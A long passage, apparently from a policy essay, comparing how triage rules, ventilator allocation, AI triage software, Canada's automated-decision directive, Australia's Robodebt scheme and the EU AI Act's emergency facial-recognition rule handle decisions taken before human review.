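| Buenos Aires | 14 | 56% | 4 (29%) |
| Birmingham | 9 | 57% | 2 (22%) |
| Bologna | 48 | 73% | 11 (23%) |
| Cu Chi, Vietnam | 3 | 75% | 1 (33%) |
| Old Bailey, London | 4 | 79% | 1 (25%) |
| Beirut | 19 | 80% | 7 (37%) |

The strong correlation (0.92) between over-triage and the death rate does not confirm that over-triage causes deaths, though Frykberg takes it to. In Beirut and Cu Chi, medical teams had to send casualties to distant hospitals, which raised both rates. Six of the seven people who died after the Beirut bombing had waited more than six hours for rescuers to reach them. The pattern holds without those two attacks, but it is then based on only 29 deaths, and one more or one fewer at the Old Bailey would have made the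 death rate there 50 percent or zero. Frykberg also describes a computer simulation of a hospital's disaster plan in which cutting over-triage from 50 to 25 percent did not improve outcomes.

Both results can be right, because the harm from over-triage depends on whether patients have to queue. Suppose a hospital has four trauma teams that each need 15 minutes per patient, so they see 16 patients an hour. If ambulances bring ten critical patients and five others, the teams reach everyone within the hour. If they bring ten critical patients and 30 others in random order, the teams will on average reach only four of the ten in that time. A hospital with ten teams would see all 40 within the hour, and the same over-triage would do no harm. In the threshold for acting before review, the harm from a false alarm, C, therefore grows once people start to queue, rather than staying fixed.

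Frykberg's remedy is a second triage point outside the hospital, where an experienced person screens casualties again before they reach the trauma teams. This makes sense even if over-triage explains only part of the deaths, because the extra check uses few scarce resources. The broader evidence remains limited. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a 2025 update of a clinical guideline, found enough research to support recommendations only on triage training and regular exercises.

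### A third of visits in the wrong category

Ordinary emergency visits provide far better data. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2020. It compared the urgency level the nurse chose with the treatment and tests the patient later received. By that standard, nurses chose the wrong level in 32 percent of visits, too high in 29 percent and too low in 3 percent. These are shares of all visits, so they are not comparable with Frykberg's percentages.

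The small figure for under-triage is misleading because few patients are critically ill. Nurses put only 66 percent of the patients who needed the most serious kinds of treatment in level 1 or 2. This standard is harsh, since it depends partly on what happened after triage, and some patients who looked stable got worse later. Even so, nurses put some people with strokes and septic shock in the lower levels. The Emergency Nurses Association has since revised the index, and the study cannot show whether the new version works better.

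After adjusting for other differences, Sax and colleagues also found that Black patients were about 18 percent more likely than white patients to be assigned too low an urgency level, and 5 percent more likely to be assigned too high a one. A published rule does not prevent this when one of its steps requires a hurried person to judge whether the situation seems high-risk. An agency that checks only its overall error rate would not notice the disparity.

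### Deciding who gets a ventilator

A patient with failing lungs may die within hours without a ventilator, and in a severe pandemic there may not be enough ventilators. Under the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015), the treating doctor examines the patient and passes the clinical data to a triage officer or committee. The officer or committee, rather than the doctor, decides whether the patient gets a ventilator, and does so without meeting the patient.

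The committee first rules out patients who would die almost at once even with treatment. It gives the others a colour according to their chance of surviving the present illness. Red patients, who will probably live with a ventilator and die without one, come first. Yellow patients, whose chances are uncertain, get any ventilators that remain. Blue patients have the highest risk of death and receive other care, and green patients do not need a ventilator. If several red patients have equal chances and only one ventilator is available, children go before adults, and the committee otherwise draws lots.

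Most of the deliberation over New York's triage rules took place years before any emergency. The state published a draft in 2007, held 13 focus groups in 2011, and consulted clinicians and lawyers. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law considered and rejected first come, first served, the doctor's unaided judgement, priority for health workers, and old age as a reason for refusal. A committee that meets during an emergency does not have to reopen those arguments. Eisenhower's officials also deliberated in advance, but in secret, so nobody whom the orders might have affected could object.

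The guidelines also limit appeals. Before a decision takes effect, a family can object that the committee made a procedural mistake, such as overlooking part of the clinical data, but cannot challenge the rule itself. Reviewers periodically go through all past cases to improve future decisions. This is a reasonable compromise when each day spent on an appeal keeps a machine from another patient, though the later review cannot help a patient who has already died.

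### Trials with an end date

New York's scheme gives patients ventilators on a trial basis. The committee reassesses each patient after 48 hours, after 120 hours, and every 48 hours after that. A patient must have improved to keep the ventilator. Staff tell the family at the start that they will remove the ventilator if the patient does not meet the criteria.

Doctors call this a time-limited trial. A doctor with a gasping patient and an available ventilator can start treatment without being sure it will work, and leave the harder judgement to the committee, which will have two days of evidence. Doctors find out whether a patient responds to a ventilator only by using one, whereas the owner of wild land in the economists' example learns its value just by waiting.

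The choice is only partly reversible. Staff can switch the ventilator off, but the patient will then probably die. Meanwhile, the next patient in line may die before the two-day trial ends. Shorter trials would free ventilators sooner but would take them from patients who recover slowly. The task force planned for influenza, but in 2020 many survivors of severe COVID-19 needed a ventilator for more than a week.

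Doctors, lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether taking a ventilator away is worse than never providing it. Powell, Christ and Birkhead's *Allocation of Ventilators in a Public Health Disaster* describes an earlier New York proposal that allowed both. Those who see no moral difference argue that a poor chance of survival is as good a reason to withdraw a ventilator as to withhold one, and that otherwise whoever arrives first keeps the machine, however slim their chances. Their opponents reply that a patient already on a ventilator depends on it, and that removing it without consent feels to many doctors like killing. A prosecutor might also treat it as killing, and the task force warned that no New York statute protected doctors who followed its advice.

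In 2022, Germany's parliament banned doctors from ending one patient's intensive care to treat another with better prospects if the first could still survive. The constitutional court struck the law down in 2025, ruling that the federal parliament had no power to pass it.

New York's rule falls in between. A committee can remove a ventilator for the sake of a red patient, but generally only after a scheduled assessment, and it must take from blue patients before yellow ones. It never takes one from a red patient, even if another red patient is waiting. Some such limit is probably necessary if patients are to trust the hospital. But a complete ban on withdrawal would make the decision to start final, and doctors would have to make that decision in the first hour, when they know least.

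### Software at the triage desk

Several companies now sell software that recommends a triage level. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a June 2026 economic evaluation covering several American sites, describes a system that estimates a patient's risk of intensive care or death, emergency surgery, and hospital admission. It bases these estimates on the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems. Within seconds the nurse sees a recommended level from 1 to 5, with reasons in plain language, and can choose a different level. Limiting such a system to advice is the most cautious way to use it, and the value of that advice depends on whether nurses can tell when the software is wrong.

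Evidence that such systems help patients is still limited. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a 2025 review, included only six studies, the smallest with 146 patients. The boldest result since then is in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), a trial that randomly assigned 18,000 patients to AI-supported triage, the Emergency Severity Index or Britain's Manchester system. Patients triaged with AI support had 61 percent lower odds of dying in the department than those triaged with the Manchester system.

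An effect that large from sorting alone is hard to believe. In a simple comparison of two groups of 6,000, a confidence interval as narrow as the one Boğa reports would require roughly 500 deaths. That is about 4 percent of patients, while the death rate in emergency departments is normally well under 1 percent. Other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on it.

AI systems have become very good at diagnosis. Microsoft AI published a study in *Science* in October 2026 and summarised it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. On very difficult cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80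 and 47 percent.

If the results hold for real patients, hospitals should use such a system for advice. But whether staff can act on that advice without checking it depends on what happens when the system is wrong, as well as on how accurate it is. Suppose the system is 85 percent sure that a patient's stroke comes from a clot. A drug can dissolve the clot and works best within the first hours, but if the stroke is a bleed, the drug may kill the patient. A brain scan takes minutes, so the hospital should scan first. Now suppose the system is 85 percent sure that a confused diabetic has low blood sugar. If a blood test is not immediately available, a nurse can give sugar at once, because an unnecessary dose does little harm.

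Sax and colleagues' data suggest where software could safely act fast. Among level 3 patients who should have been in level 2 because of a drug they needed, about half had received a concentrated sugar solution, and more than half of those were taking insulin or a similar medicine. Sax and colleagues propose an automatic flag for such patients. A hospital could go further and let software move patients up the queue immediately, while allowing only nurses to move them down. The humanitarian aid model that may queue a household but not reject it follows the same principle. The hospital would still have to limit upgrades, because each one delays other patients when the department is crowded.

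### Where government differs from a hospital

Americans made more than 143 million emergency visits in 2018, and staff usually learn within hours or days whether a patient was sicker than they had thought. Hospitals can therefore measure a triage rule's errors and revise it. Even within medicine, rarer emergencies provide less evidence. Researchers had 5.3 million visits for studying the Emergency Severity Index and 294 critically injured survivors for studying triage after bombings. They had no cases for New York's ventilator rules, because the state did not put them into force even in the spring of 2020. In the amount of evidence available, decisions about war or a failing bank are closer to the ventilator rules than to routine triage.

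Patients also do not study START to plan attacks on the people who apply it, though some exaggerate their pain to be seen sooner. Frykberg describes how some bombers exploit the rescue effort by setting off a second bomb once rescuers have gathered, so he wants medical staff to stay away from the scene and set up triage at a distance. This delays help for the wounded, which would be a mistake after a train crash, but it protects the people who have to treat them.

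A patient given too low a triage level often gets visibly worse in front of a nurse, but when someone wrongly loses a benefit, the hardship happens at home, and the benefits office may not find out unless that person complains. The office's errors are therefore harder to notice, even though it may look like the closest match to a hospital because it has thousands of similar cases and few adversaries.

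## Canada's impact levels and Australia's Robodebt scheme

Before Canada's federal departments start using software that helps decide on benefits, permits and visas, they grade it, and the grade determines whether a person has to make the final decision. A benefits office has to predict the harm its mistakes could do because it rarely sees how they affect people. The grading rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that oversees government administration.

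In 2024 the directive had four levels, and it described them partly by how reversible a decision's effects were and how long they lasted.

| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Public notice | Expert reviewers | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | None | None | Software may decide | None |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible, short-term | Plain-language notice | At least one | Software may decide | None |
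| III | High | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | Notice and published documentation | At least one | A person | Deputy head |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | Notice and published documentation | At least two | A person | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is a department's most senior civil servant. The boundary between Levels II and III matters most, because software may make decisions alone only at Levels I and II. The levels don't account for urgency, which suits decisions about permits and pensions better than it would suit decisions about a flood or a missile.

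### How a questionnaire sets the level

A department finds its level by filling in a questionnaire. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, for measures such as audit trails, bias tests and a way to appeal, takes 15 percent off its risk score. Every department then divides its risk score by 169. A result of up to 25 percent means Level I, up to 50 percent Level II, up to 75 percent Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

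Suppose a department wants software to decide which disability allowances to renew, and its answers produce these invented scores.

| Risk area | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 8 | 15 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 28 | 52 |
| Data | 28 | 55 |
| Total | 93 | 169 |

The total of 93 points is 55 percent of the maximum, so the software is at Level III and a person must make each final decision. Because the department has 62 mitigation points, just over 80 percent of the maximum, it can reduce the total to 79. That is 47 percent, which puts the software at Level II and allows it to stop people's allowances on its own. With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed at Level III.

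Good safeguards reduce harm, so giving credit for them makes sense. But a single point should not decide whether a disabled person's case reaches an official, especially when many of the points are for consultation and paperwork that may not help that person.

Adding up the scores also lets a low risk in one area offset a high risk in another. A system with the full 52 points for impact, the full 8 for the type of decision and none for anything else would score 36 percent, which is Level II. No real system would score zero on data and design, but this example shows how little an irreversible effect counts by itself. An agency that used the worst answer instead of the total would send such a decision to a person even if the data were clean.

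The instructions make this worse by telling departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. A department that has never asked whether its mistakes are reversible can therefore record them as harmless, when it should find out first.

Expert reviewers may catch such errors. The secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells them to check the answers first and to stop if the level looks wrong. It suggests allowing one to three months, which is feasible because they review each system once, not each decision. However, reviewers only see projects at Level II or above, so if a department wrongly scores a project at Level I, nobody outside the department has to check it.

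### Reversibility after the fourth review

The secretariat reviews the directive every two years. Before the fourth review, its 2024 page on the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* described the levels as "distinguished based on criteria of reversibility and expected duration". The current page lists those two criteria alongside the setting in which the software operates and the risks of its data.

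The consultation slides, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), explain that officials wanted the descriptions of the levels to reflect what the questionnaire measures. In the secretariat's draft wording in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), Level IV still meant "irreversible and perpetual" effects, but also a very risky setting and very risky data.

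The new description is more accurate. Even in 2024, the whole impact area supplied at most 42 of 126 points, and reversibility was only one of its topics. The area's share has since fallen from 33 to 31 percent. Officials could instead have kept the old description and changed the scoring so that an irreversible effect always led to Level III or above. A manager who reads the new wording has less reason to think that irreversible harm alone calls for a human decision.

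Other proposals would have helped people harmed by a mistake. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overruled the software, and use those records to correct it. Ways to challenge a decision would have to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". The draft also required public notice and an assistant deputy minister's approval even at Level I. It added a question about how badly people would be affected if the software wrongly included or overlooked them.

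The secretariat published the revised directive in June 2025. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to Button's company blog post *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. The questionnaire now has 65 risk questions, up from 51, and departments must reapprove their published assessments whenever they update them.

### Letting software say yes

Canada's immigration department uses a simpler rule: its software may approve an applicant's eligibility, but it may not refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. In 2018 the department began sorting visitor visa applications from China and India by computer, and it later extended the method to all other countries. The software identifies routine applications using rules drawn from past decisions and officers' experience, and it can approve those applicants' eligibility, which mostly means accepting that the person is a genuine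 visitor who will go home. An officer still checks for a criminal record or a security risk before issuing the visa. All other applications go to officers for a full assessment. The department put the system at Level II.

Such sorting falls under the directive even though officers make the final decisions. The secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to software that sorts applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria, and to software that only gives an officer a score or a summary.

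The rule is to automate the favourable answer, as with triage software that may move patients up the queue but not down. Suppose a woman in Delhi applies for a visa to attend her brother's funeral in Toronto on Friday. If an officer wrongly refuses her, the decision is legally reversible because she can apply again or ask a court to review it, but the funeral will be over long before a court hears the case. If the software wrongly approves her, the department can cancel the visa, or a border officer can turn her back at the airport. A person who gets what they asked for also has little reason to demand a hearing, so a quick approval avoids most of the due process problems of a quick refusal.

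The rule works only if a wrong approval does little harm, and that depends on who is harmed. The directive also applies to permission to sell a medicine, where approval pleases the manufacturer but a mistake harms patients. A wrong approval can even hurt the person who receives it. If a benefits office overpays someone for a year, that person may have spent the money on rent by the time the office asks for it back.

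Even if the software refuses nobody, people whose applications it does not approve may also wait longer. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a week. Of these, 600 are simple and take an officer ten minutes each, and 400 are complex and take 40 minutes each, for a total of 367 hours of work. Software that handles the simple ones removes 60 percent of the applications but only 27 percent of the work. If managers keep all the officers, the complex cases move faster. If they cut staff by 60 percent to match the drop in applications, the remaining officers have 147 hours for 267 hours of work. The backlog then grows by 180 cases a week, and people with complex applications wait longer than they did before the software.

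Those people may not be a random group, because software that learns from past approvals will tend to speed up applicants who resemble those officers used to approve. *When is a Decision Automated?* describes a cruder British system, the Home Office's "visa streaming" tool, which placed applicants in three risk levels from 2015 to 2020, partly by nationality. Campaigners argued that a nationality with many refusals got a higher risk rating, which led to more refusals. The Home Office promised in 2020 to stop using the tool. Officers in Canada could likewise treat an application as riskier just because the software has not approved it. A department can test for this by mixing some routine applications into the officers' pile without telling them and comparing the results.

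### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia automated decisions that went against welfare recipients. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, pays benefits fortnightly and reduces them when recipients earn money, so they have to report their earnings every two weeks. From 2015, and on a large scale from September 2016, Centrelink used software to look for people who had reported too little. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, needed only data matching and arithmetic, not machine learning.

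The software compared the earnings each person had reported with the yearly total that employers had given the tax office. If the tax office's figure was higher, Centrelink wrote to the person and asked them to confirm or correct it. If they did not reply or could not supply details for each fortnight, the software spread the yearly total evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year. It then calculated the benefit due on those average earnings, and Centrelink demanded repayment of anything it had paid above that amount, often with a 10 percent recovery fee.

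A hypothetical student had no work for half the year and claimed benefits, then worked full-time for the other half and claimed nothing. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

- She received A$550 in each of 13 fortnights without work, A$7,150 in all, and was entitled to every dollar of it.
- She then earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 for the year.
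- The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.
- On those earnings her benefit would have been A$100 a fortnight, or A$1,300 for the 13 fortnights in which she claimed.
- It therefore reports a debt of A$5,850, and the recovery fee raises this to A$6,435. She owes nothing.

Averaging yearly income across fortnights is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people usually claim benefits in the part of the year when they earn least, so averaging tends to overstate their earnings in those weeks. The method was least reliable for people in casual and seasonal work, who are also among the most likely to need benefits between jobs.

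Centrelink used tax data before Robodebt, but its officers treated a mismatch as a lead to investigate, often by asking the employer for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find the payslips themselves, sometimes for jobs that had ended five years earlier.

Centrelink also treated silence as agreement. The software went ahead unless the recipient of the letter objected, so a person who had moved house and never saw it could acquire a debt in the same way as someone who had read it and agreed.

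None of this was urgent, because the alleged overpayments were often years old and another month would have cost the government almost nothing. Suppose the debt is A$3,000 and a month's delay costs A$10 in interest. Suppose also that a wrong demand does A$300 of harm that a later refund will not repair, and that an officer would catch nine wrong demands in ten. Under the formula for acting before review, Centrelink should send the demand unchecked only if the debt is at least 96 percent likely to be right. If the officer's time costs A$60, the threshold falls to 75 percent. A method that guesses when a casual worker earned their money is unlikely to meet either threshold.

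### Refunds and lasting harm

The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, just over three years after the large-scale launch. Days later it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was unlawful. In May 2020 it promised refunds, and in November it settled a class action. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million.

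The scheme's financial effects were largely reversible. The government cancelled the unpaid debts and returned what it had collected. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, which is less than A$300 for each person who had paid, before legal costs. In September 2025, after evidence from a public inquiry led lawyers to reopen the case, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

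That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". People told the commission about anxiety and depression, borrowing to pay debts they did not owe, and the shame of being treated as cheats. Two mothers gave evidence about sons who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. Holmes was confident these were not the only such deaths.

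The commission showed that refunds could not repair all the harm, although nobody can say how many suicides the scheme contributed to, because the cause of a suicide is hard to prove. A person who sold a car to pay a false debt in 2017 and got the money back in 2020 had been without the car for three years and may have lost a job because of it. An official would have put Robodebt on the fast track if they asked only whether Centrelink could withdraw a debt, and on the slow track if they also asked what the debt might do to someone with no savings.

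By the commission's figures, the scheme also cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

### The means to contest a decision

The refunds came late partly because few people could show that their debts were wrong. Contesting a debt took old payslips, an internet connection, long waits on the phone and some confidence that a government department could be mistaken. An accountant with good records might have cleared up a debt in an afternoon, but someone who was ill, or whose former employer had closed, might have found it easier to pay. The reversibility of a debt letter therefore depended on who received it, and for some people it was close to final.

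People who did appeal often won, but that did not stop the scheme. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled in several cases that averaged income did not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal them to a more public forum. Centrelink corrected the individual debts and kept using the method for everyone else.

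The government's power to cancel debts also helped delay a ruling. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it as zero, which threatened to leave the court with nothing to decide. The government also cancelled the debt of a second challenger, Deanna Amato, whose tax refund Centrelink had taken, but her claim for interest kept the case going until the government conceded. An agency that can quietly reverse contested decisions can keep making the same mistake in cases nobody contests.

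Lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging might not be lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and better help for recipients, but did not settle whether the debts were legal. The government obtained the solicitor-general's opinion in September 2019 and dropped the method within two months. A legal opinion takes weeks, so ministers could have had one before the first letter went out.

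Canada's rules would have caught some of this. A department would have had to publish an assessment, and at Level II an expert would have reviewed it. But an official in 2024 could well have described a debt that the department can cancel as "likely reversible", and the software could then have issued debts without a person involved. The software might also have avoided assessment altogether, because the secretariat's guide excludes software that only automates calculations or applies clear legal criteria. Averaging looks like a calculation, although it replaces an officer's judgement about when someone worked. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays several benefits, is outside the directive by law.

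Reviewing a decision afterwards is therefore worth little unless the reviewer can stop the method as well as correct the case. This also applies to the later review that European law allows for some urgent police searches with facial recognition. The agency making the decisions also has to look for errors itself. Holmes recommended a legal framework for automated government decisions, with plain explanations and a clear route to review, and a body empowered to monitor and audit them. Such a body could act on a pattern across complaints, which no single recipient can see.

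### Many small decisions

Suppose that one wrong debt in 10,000 under Robodebt led to a harm as grave as a death or the loss of a home. An official who approved a single letter might reasonably have thought that risk very small. Across 433,000 people, though, the expected number of such harms is 43, and at least one is practically certain. A department that grades decisions one at a time will call each of them reversible and miss their combined harm.

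Speed also increases the total because a faulty method keeps running until someone stops it. At the old rate of 20,000 cases a year, a method that lasted three years would have reached 60,000 people. At 20,000 letters a week, it would have produced about three million. Centrelink did not keep up that pace, but it still made far more mistakes than its officers could have made by hand. A decision that is safe to automate at 100 a week may therefore not be safe at 20,000.

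The errors were easy to find because they had a common cause. Even if only one averaged debt in five had been wrong, a random sample of 20 would have had a 99 percent chance of including at least one wrong debt. Two officers with access to payslips could have checked that many files in a week or two. An agency can build such a check into the launch by sending a few hundred letters, investigating a sample by hand, and sending more only after the results are in. If complaints usually take three months to reach someone who can stop the software, the agency should send no more letters in three months than it could correct if all of them were wrong.

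## The European Union's emergency rule for live facial recognition

People who won their Robodebt appeals got their debts cancelled, but the software kept producing new ones. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, a later review can also stop the method. In an emergency, police may start searching live camera footage for a face before anyone outside the force has approved it. They must request approval within 24 hours, and they must stop searching if it is refused.

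Live facial recognition software turns each passing face into a string of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watch list. It only calculates how alike two faces are (Il Post, *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica*, 2026), so a match does not prove identity.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans most police use of live facial recognition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only when a system identifies people remotely, in real time, in a place open to the public and for law enforcement. Searching last week's recordings falls under looser rules. The European Parliament had backed a complete ban in June 2023, but according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*, the deal reached that December allowed some uses. Police may use the software to search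 for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes such as murder and kidnapping.

Each use normally needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority whose decision binds the police. Article 5, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows approval only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the search is necessary and proportionate.

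In urgent cases, police may start a live facial recognition search before getting approval. Recital 35 of the EU AI Act reserves this for cases in which it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get approval first. Police must then keep the search to the minimum necessary and explain why they did not ask earlier. In effect, they have to show that they needed to act before a judge could decide.

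### An abduction, hour by hour

Suppose a man pulls a seven-year-old girl into a car outside her school. A neighbour recognises him, and police soon have photographs of the man and the girl.

| Time | What happens | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | The man drives away with the girl | Nothing yet |
| 17:00 | Police find the car empty outside the main railway station; the duty judge is in a hearing until 20:00 | Prior approval, unless police cannot get it in time |
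| 17:10 | Police start searching the station's live footage for the two faces | As few cameras and faces as possible |
| 17:40 | The software flags a man on platform 6; officers stop him, check his papers and let him go | No decision with an adverse legal effect based on the match alone |
| 18:00 | Police send the judge a written request | A request without undue delay, and by 17:10 the next day at the latest |
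| 20:00 | The judge rules | After a refusal, police stop at once and delete the data |

A 2006 study for the attorney general of Washington State examined American cases in which an abductor had murdered a child. In about three-quarters of them, the child was dead within three hours. In the example, the girl has been missing for four hours by the time the judge is free. Most abductions do not end in murder, but police need an emergency rule for the worst cases.

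Much of the urgency comes from the judge's schedule. If another judge could rule by telephone within ten minutes, the police could have had approval by 17:10 and would have no grounds for starting without it. A country that does not pay for judges to be on call therefore creates emergencies in which the rule allows police to start without approval.

The 24-hour limit applies only to the request. Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge's answer, so a search can run for more than a day before anyone outside the police has ruled on it.

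### When the software flags the wrong person

False matches can be rare. London's Metropolitan Police, which is outside the EU, scanned about three million faces in the year to September 2025 and counted ten false alerts. At that rate, a search of 60,000 people passing through the station would produce a false alert about one time in five.

Police looking for an abducted child would probably accept looser matches, because missing the girl is far worse than stopping a stranger. If the looser setting wrongly flags one passer-by in 10,000, the search produces six false alerts. If the software also finds the girl and the man in the station, two of the eight alerts are right, but if they left before 17:10, all six alerts are false.

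The ban on relying solely on the software's output is meant to protect the other six people. The ban clearly covers an arrest, but it is less clear whether a ten-minute identity check has an "adverse legal effect". An officer who glances at two pictures and agrees with the software has formally added a human judgement. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms had more time and more training for their task than that officer.

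Another article of the act requires two qualified people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. The requirement applies from December 2027, and national law may exempt the police where it would be disproportionate.

### What deletion undoes

After a refusal, police must delete the faces the system captured and the matches it produced. This prevents a good deal of harm, because a record of where 60,000 people were on a Tuesday evening could be misused for many purposes that have nothing to do with the girl.

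Under Recital 35, the deletion requirement does not cover material that police lawfully obtained under another law. The station's ordinary security recordings may therefore survive, and police may be able to search them later under the rules for recorded footage. Those rules, which also start to apply in December 2027, let police search for a suspect first and ask for approval up to 48 hours afterwards.

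Deletion does not help the man on platform 6, who has missed his train and been questioned in front of his neighbours. An officer who noticed a politician on the screen with someone unexpected will remember it. If a match leads police to a flat where they find drugs, they still have the drugs after deleting the match, and national rules on evidence determine whether a prosecutor can use them. Deletion also cannot give people back the chance to attend a demonstration they avoided because they expected cameras. The police can withdraw the order and stop the search, but they can repair only part of the harm.

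Deletion can even make one harm harder to repair. The man on platform 6 may want to complain, but the match that would prove the software's mistake no longer exists. Auditors checking how often the software is wrong lose the same evidence. A state could reduce this problem by requiring police to keep a record, without faces, of the number of people scanned, the alerts, the stops and the reasons for each stop.

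### Who decides that a case is urgent

The best argument for the rule is that police can start an urgent search immediately, but an independent judge still reviews it. Police who know they must justify a search to an outsider by the next day may also drop the weaker cases. Unlike with Robodebt, the review does not depend on a complaint. Article 5 requires the police to take the case to the judge themselves, which matters because most people scanned at a station never learn that it happened.

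Critics doubt that such a review restrains the police. In 2023 the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office warned that police use would become "the rule and not the exception" unless members of the European Parliament resisted (quoted in Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*). Police first decide whether a case is urgent. Recital 35 also leaves them to specify the safeguards for each urgent search, within limits set by national law. They then write the account that the judge reads, and nobody represents the people who were scanned. If the search ended after two hours, a later refusal comes too late to stop it.

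Article 5 requires national authorities to report each year how many requests judges decided and what the results were. Those figures will help only if they separate urgent requests from ordinary ones. Until enough figures exist, the closest evidence comes from other surveillance powers.

In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the attorney general start surveillance in an emergency and apply to a special court afterwards. The deadline for applying was 24 hours in 1978, and Congress extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. From 1979 to 2012, the court refused 11 of about 33,900 applications of all kinds, or about one in 3,000.

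Such a low rate may mean the court was lenient or the government sent it only strong cases. The rate also leaves out applications that the court changed. The presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told Congress that over three months in 2013, about 24 percent of applications underwent substantive changes before the court ruled. But a judge can narrow a search only before it happens or while it is running. For a two-hour search that is already over, the refusal rate is a better measure of what the review achieves.

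Judges may also find it hard to refuse authorization for a search that has already succeeded, though there is some reassuring evidence. In experiments published in 2011, the legal scholars Jeffrey Rachlinski, Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich asked more than 900 American judges to rule on hypothetical searches. Judges who knew that a search had found incriminating evidence ruled much like those who had to decide before the search. But no judge in the experiments had to rule against officers who had just found a missing child. A country could check its own judges by giving a second judge a sample of old requests with the outcomes removed, then comparing the rulings.

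### Italy's version

Police can use live facial recognition under Article 5 only if their country has first passed its own law allowing it. Each country may also set stricter limits or ban the practice, an option that the campaign network EDRi highlights in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*.

Italy's government approved a decree on facial recognition on 4 August 2026, after some changes. A week earlier, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026), a European Commission spokesperson had publicly reminded the government that facial recognition in public spaces is a prohibited practice. According to Il Post, police in urgent cases may start after telling a prosecutor, even just orally. They then have 24 hours to request approval, and the prosecutor has another 24 to decide, so a search could run for two days before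 anyone rules on it.

Italian law usually leaves comparable approvals in criminal cases to an impartial judge, while a prosecutor represents the prosecution. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, defended the decree by saying that prosecutors and judges share the checks, partly according to urgency, and that "the machine decides nothing" (quoted in il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026)). His defence addresses fears of automated policing, but the critics object to who does the review. A prosecutor who wants the suspect caught has a reason to approve the search. The case for acting before getting approval depends on the reviewer's independence, so Italy has weakened the rule's most important safeguard.

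Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, also objected that under the draft decree an approval could last 15 days, extendable by another 15. Urgency can justify searching during the hours before a judge is available, but not for 15 days. A long search needs a new decision based on what was learned on the first day.

The decree took time to come into effect. Zazoom's *Riconoscimento facciale il decreto del Governo tarda* (2026) reported on 10 September that the Italian government had still not formally adopted it. McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026) reported on 1 October that Italy had begun to use live facial recognition.

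Other countries have moved in the same direction, though not always under the same rule. In 2025 Hungary let police use facial recognition against people who commit petty offences, including attending a banned Pride march. None of the exceptions in Article 5 covers such offences, but the ban applies only if police match the faces live. In Germany, a parliamentary committee approved a new federal police law in July 2026. The Munich Eye's *German Federal Police Granted Expanded Surveillance Powers with New Legislation* describes the law as allowing real-time surveillance with AI, a phrase that can also cover software that looks for unusual movements without identifying anyone.

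### Untested software in an emergency

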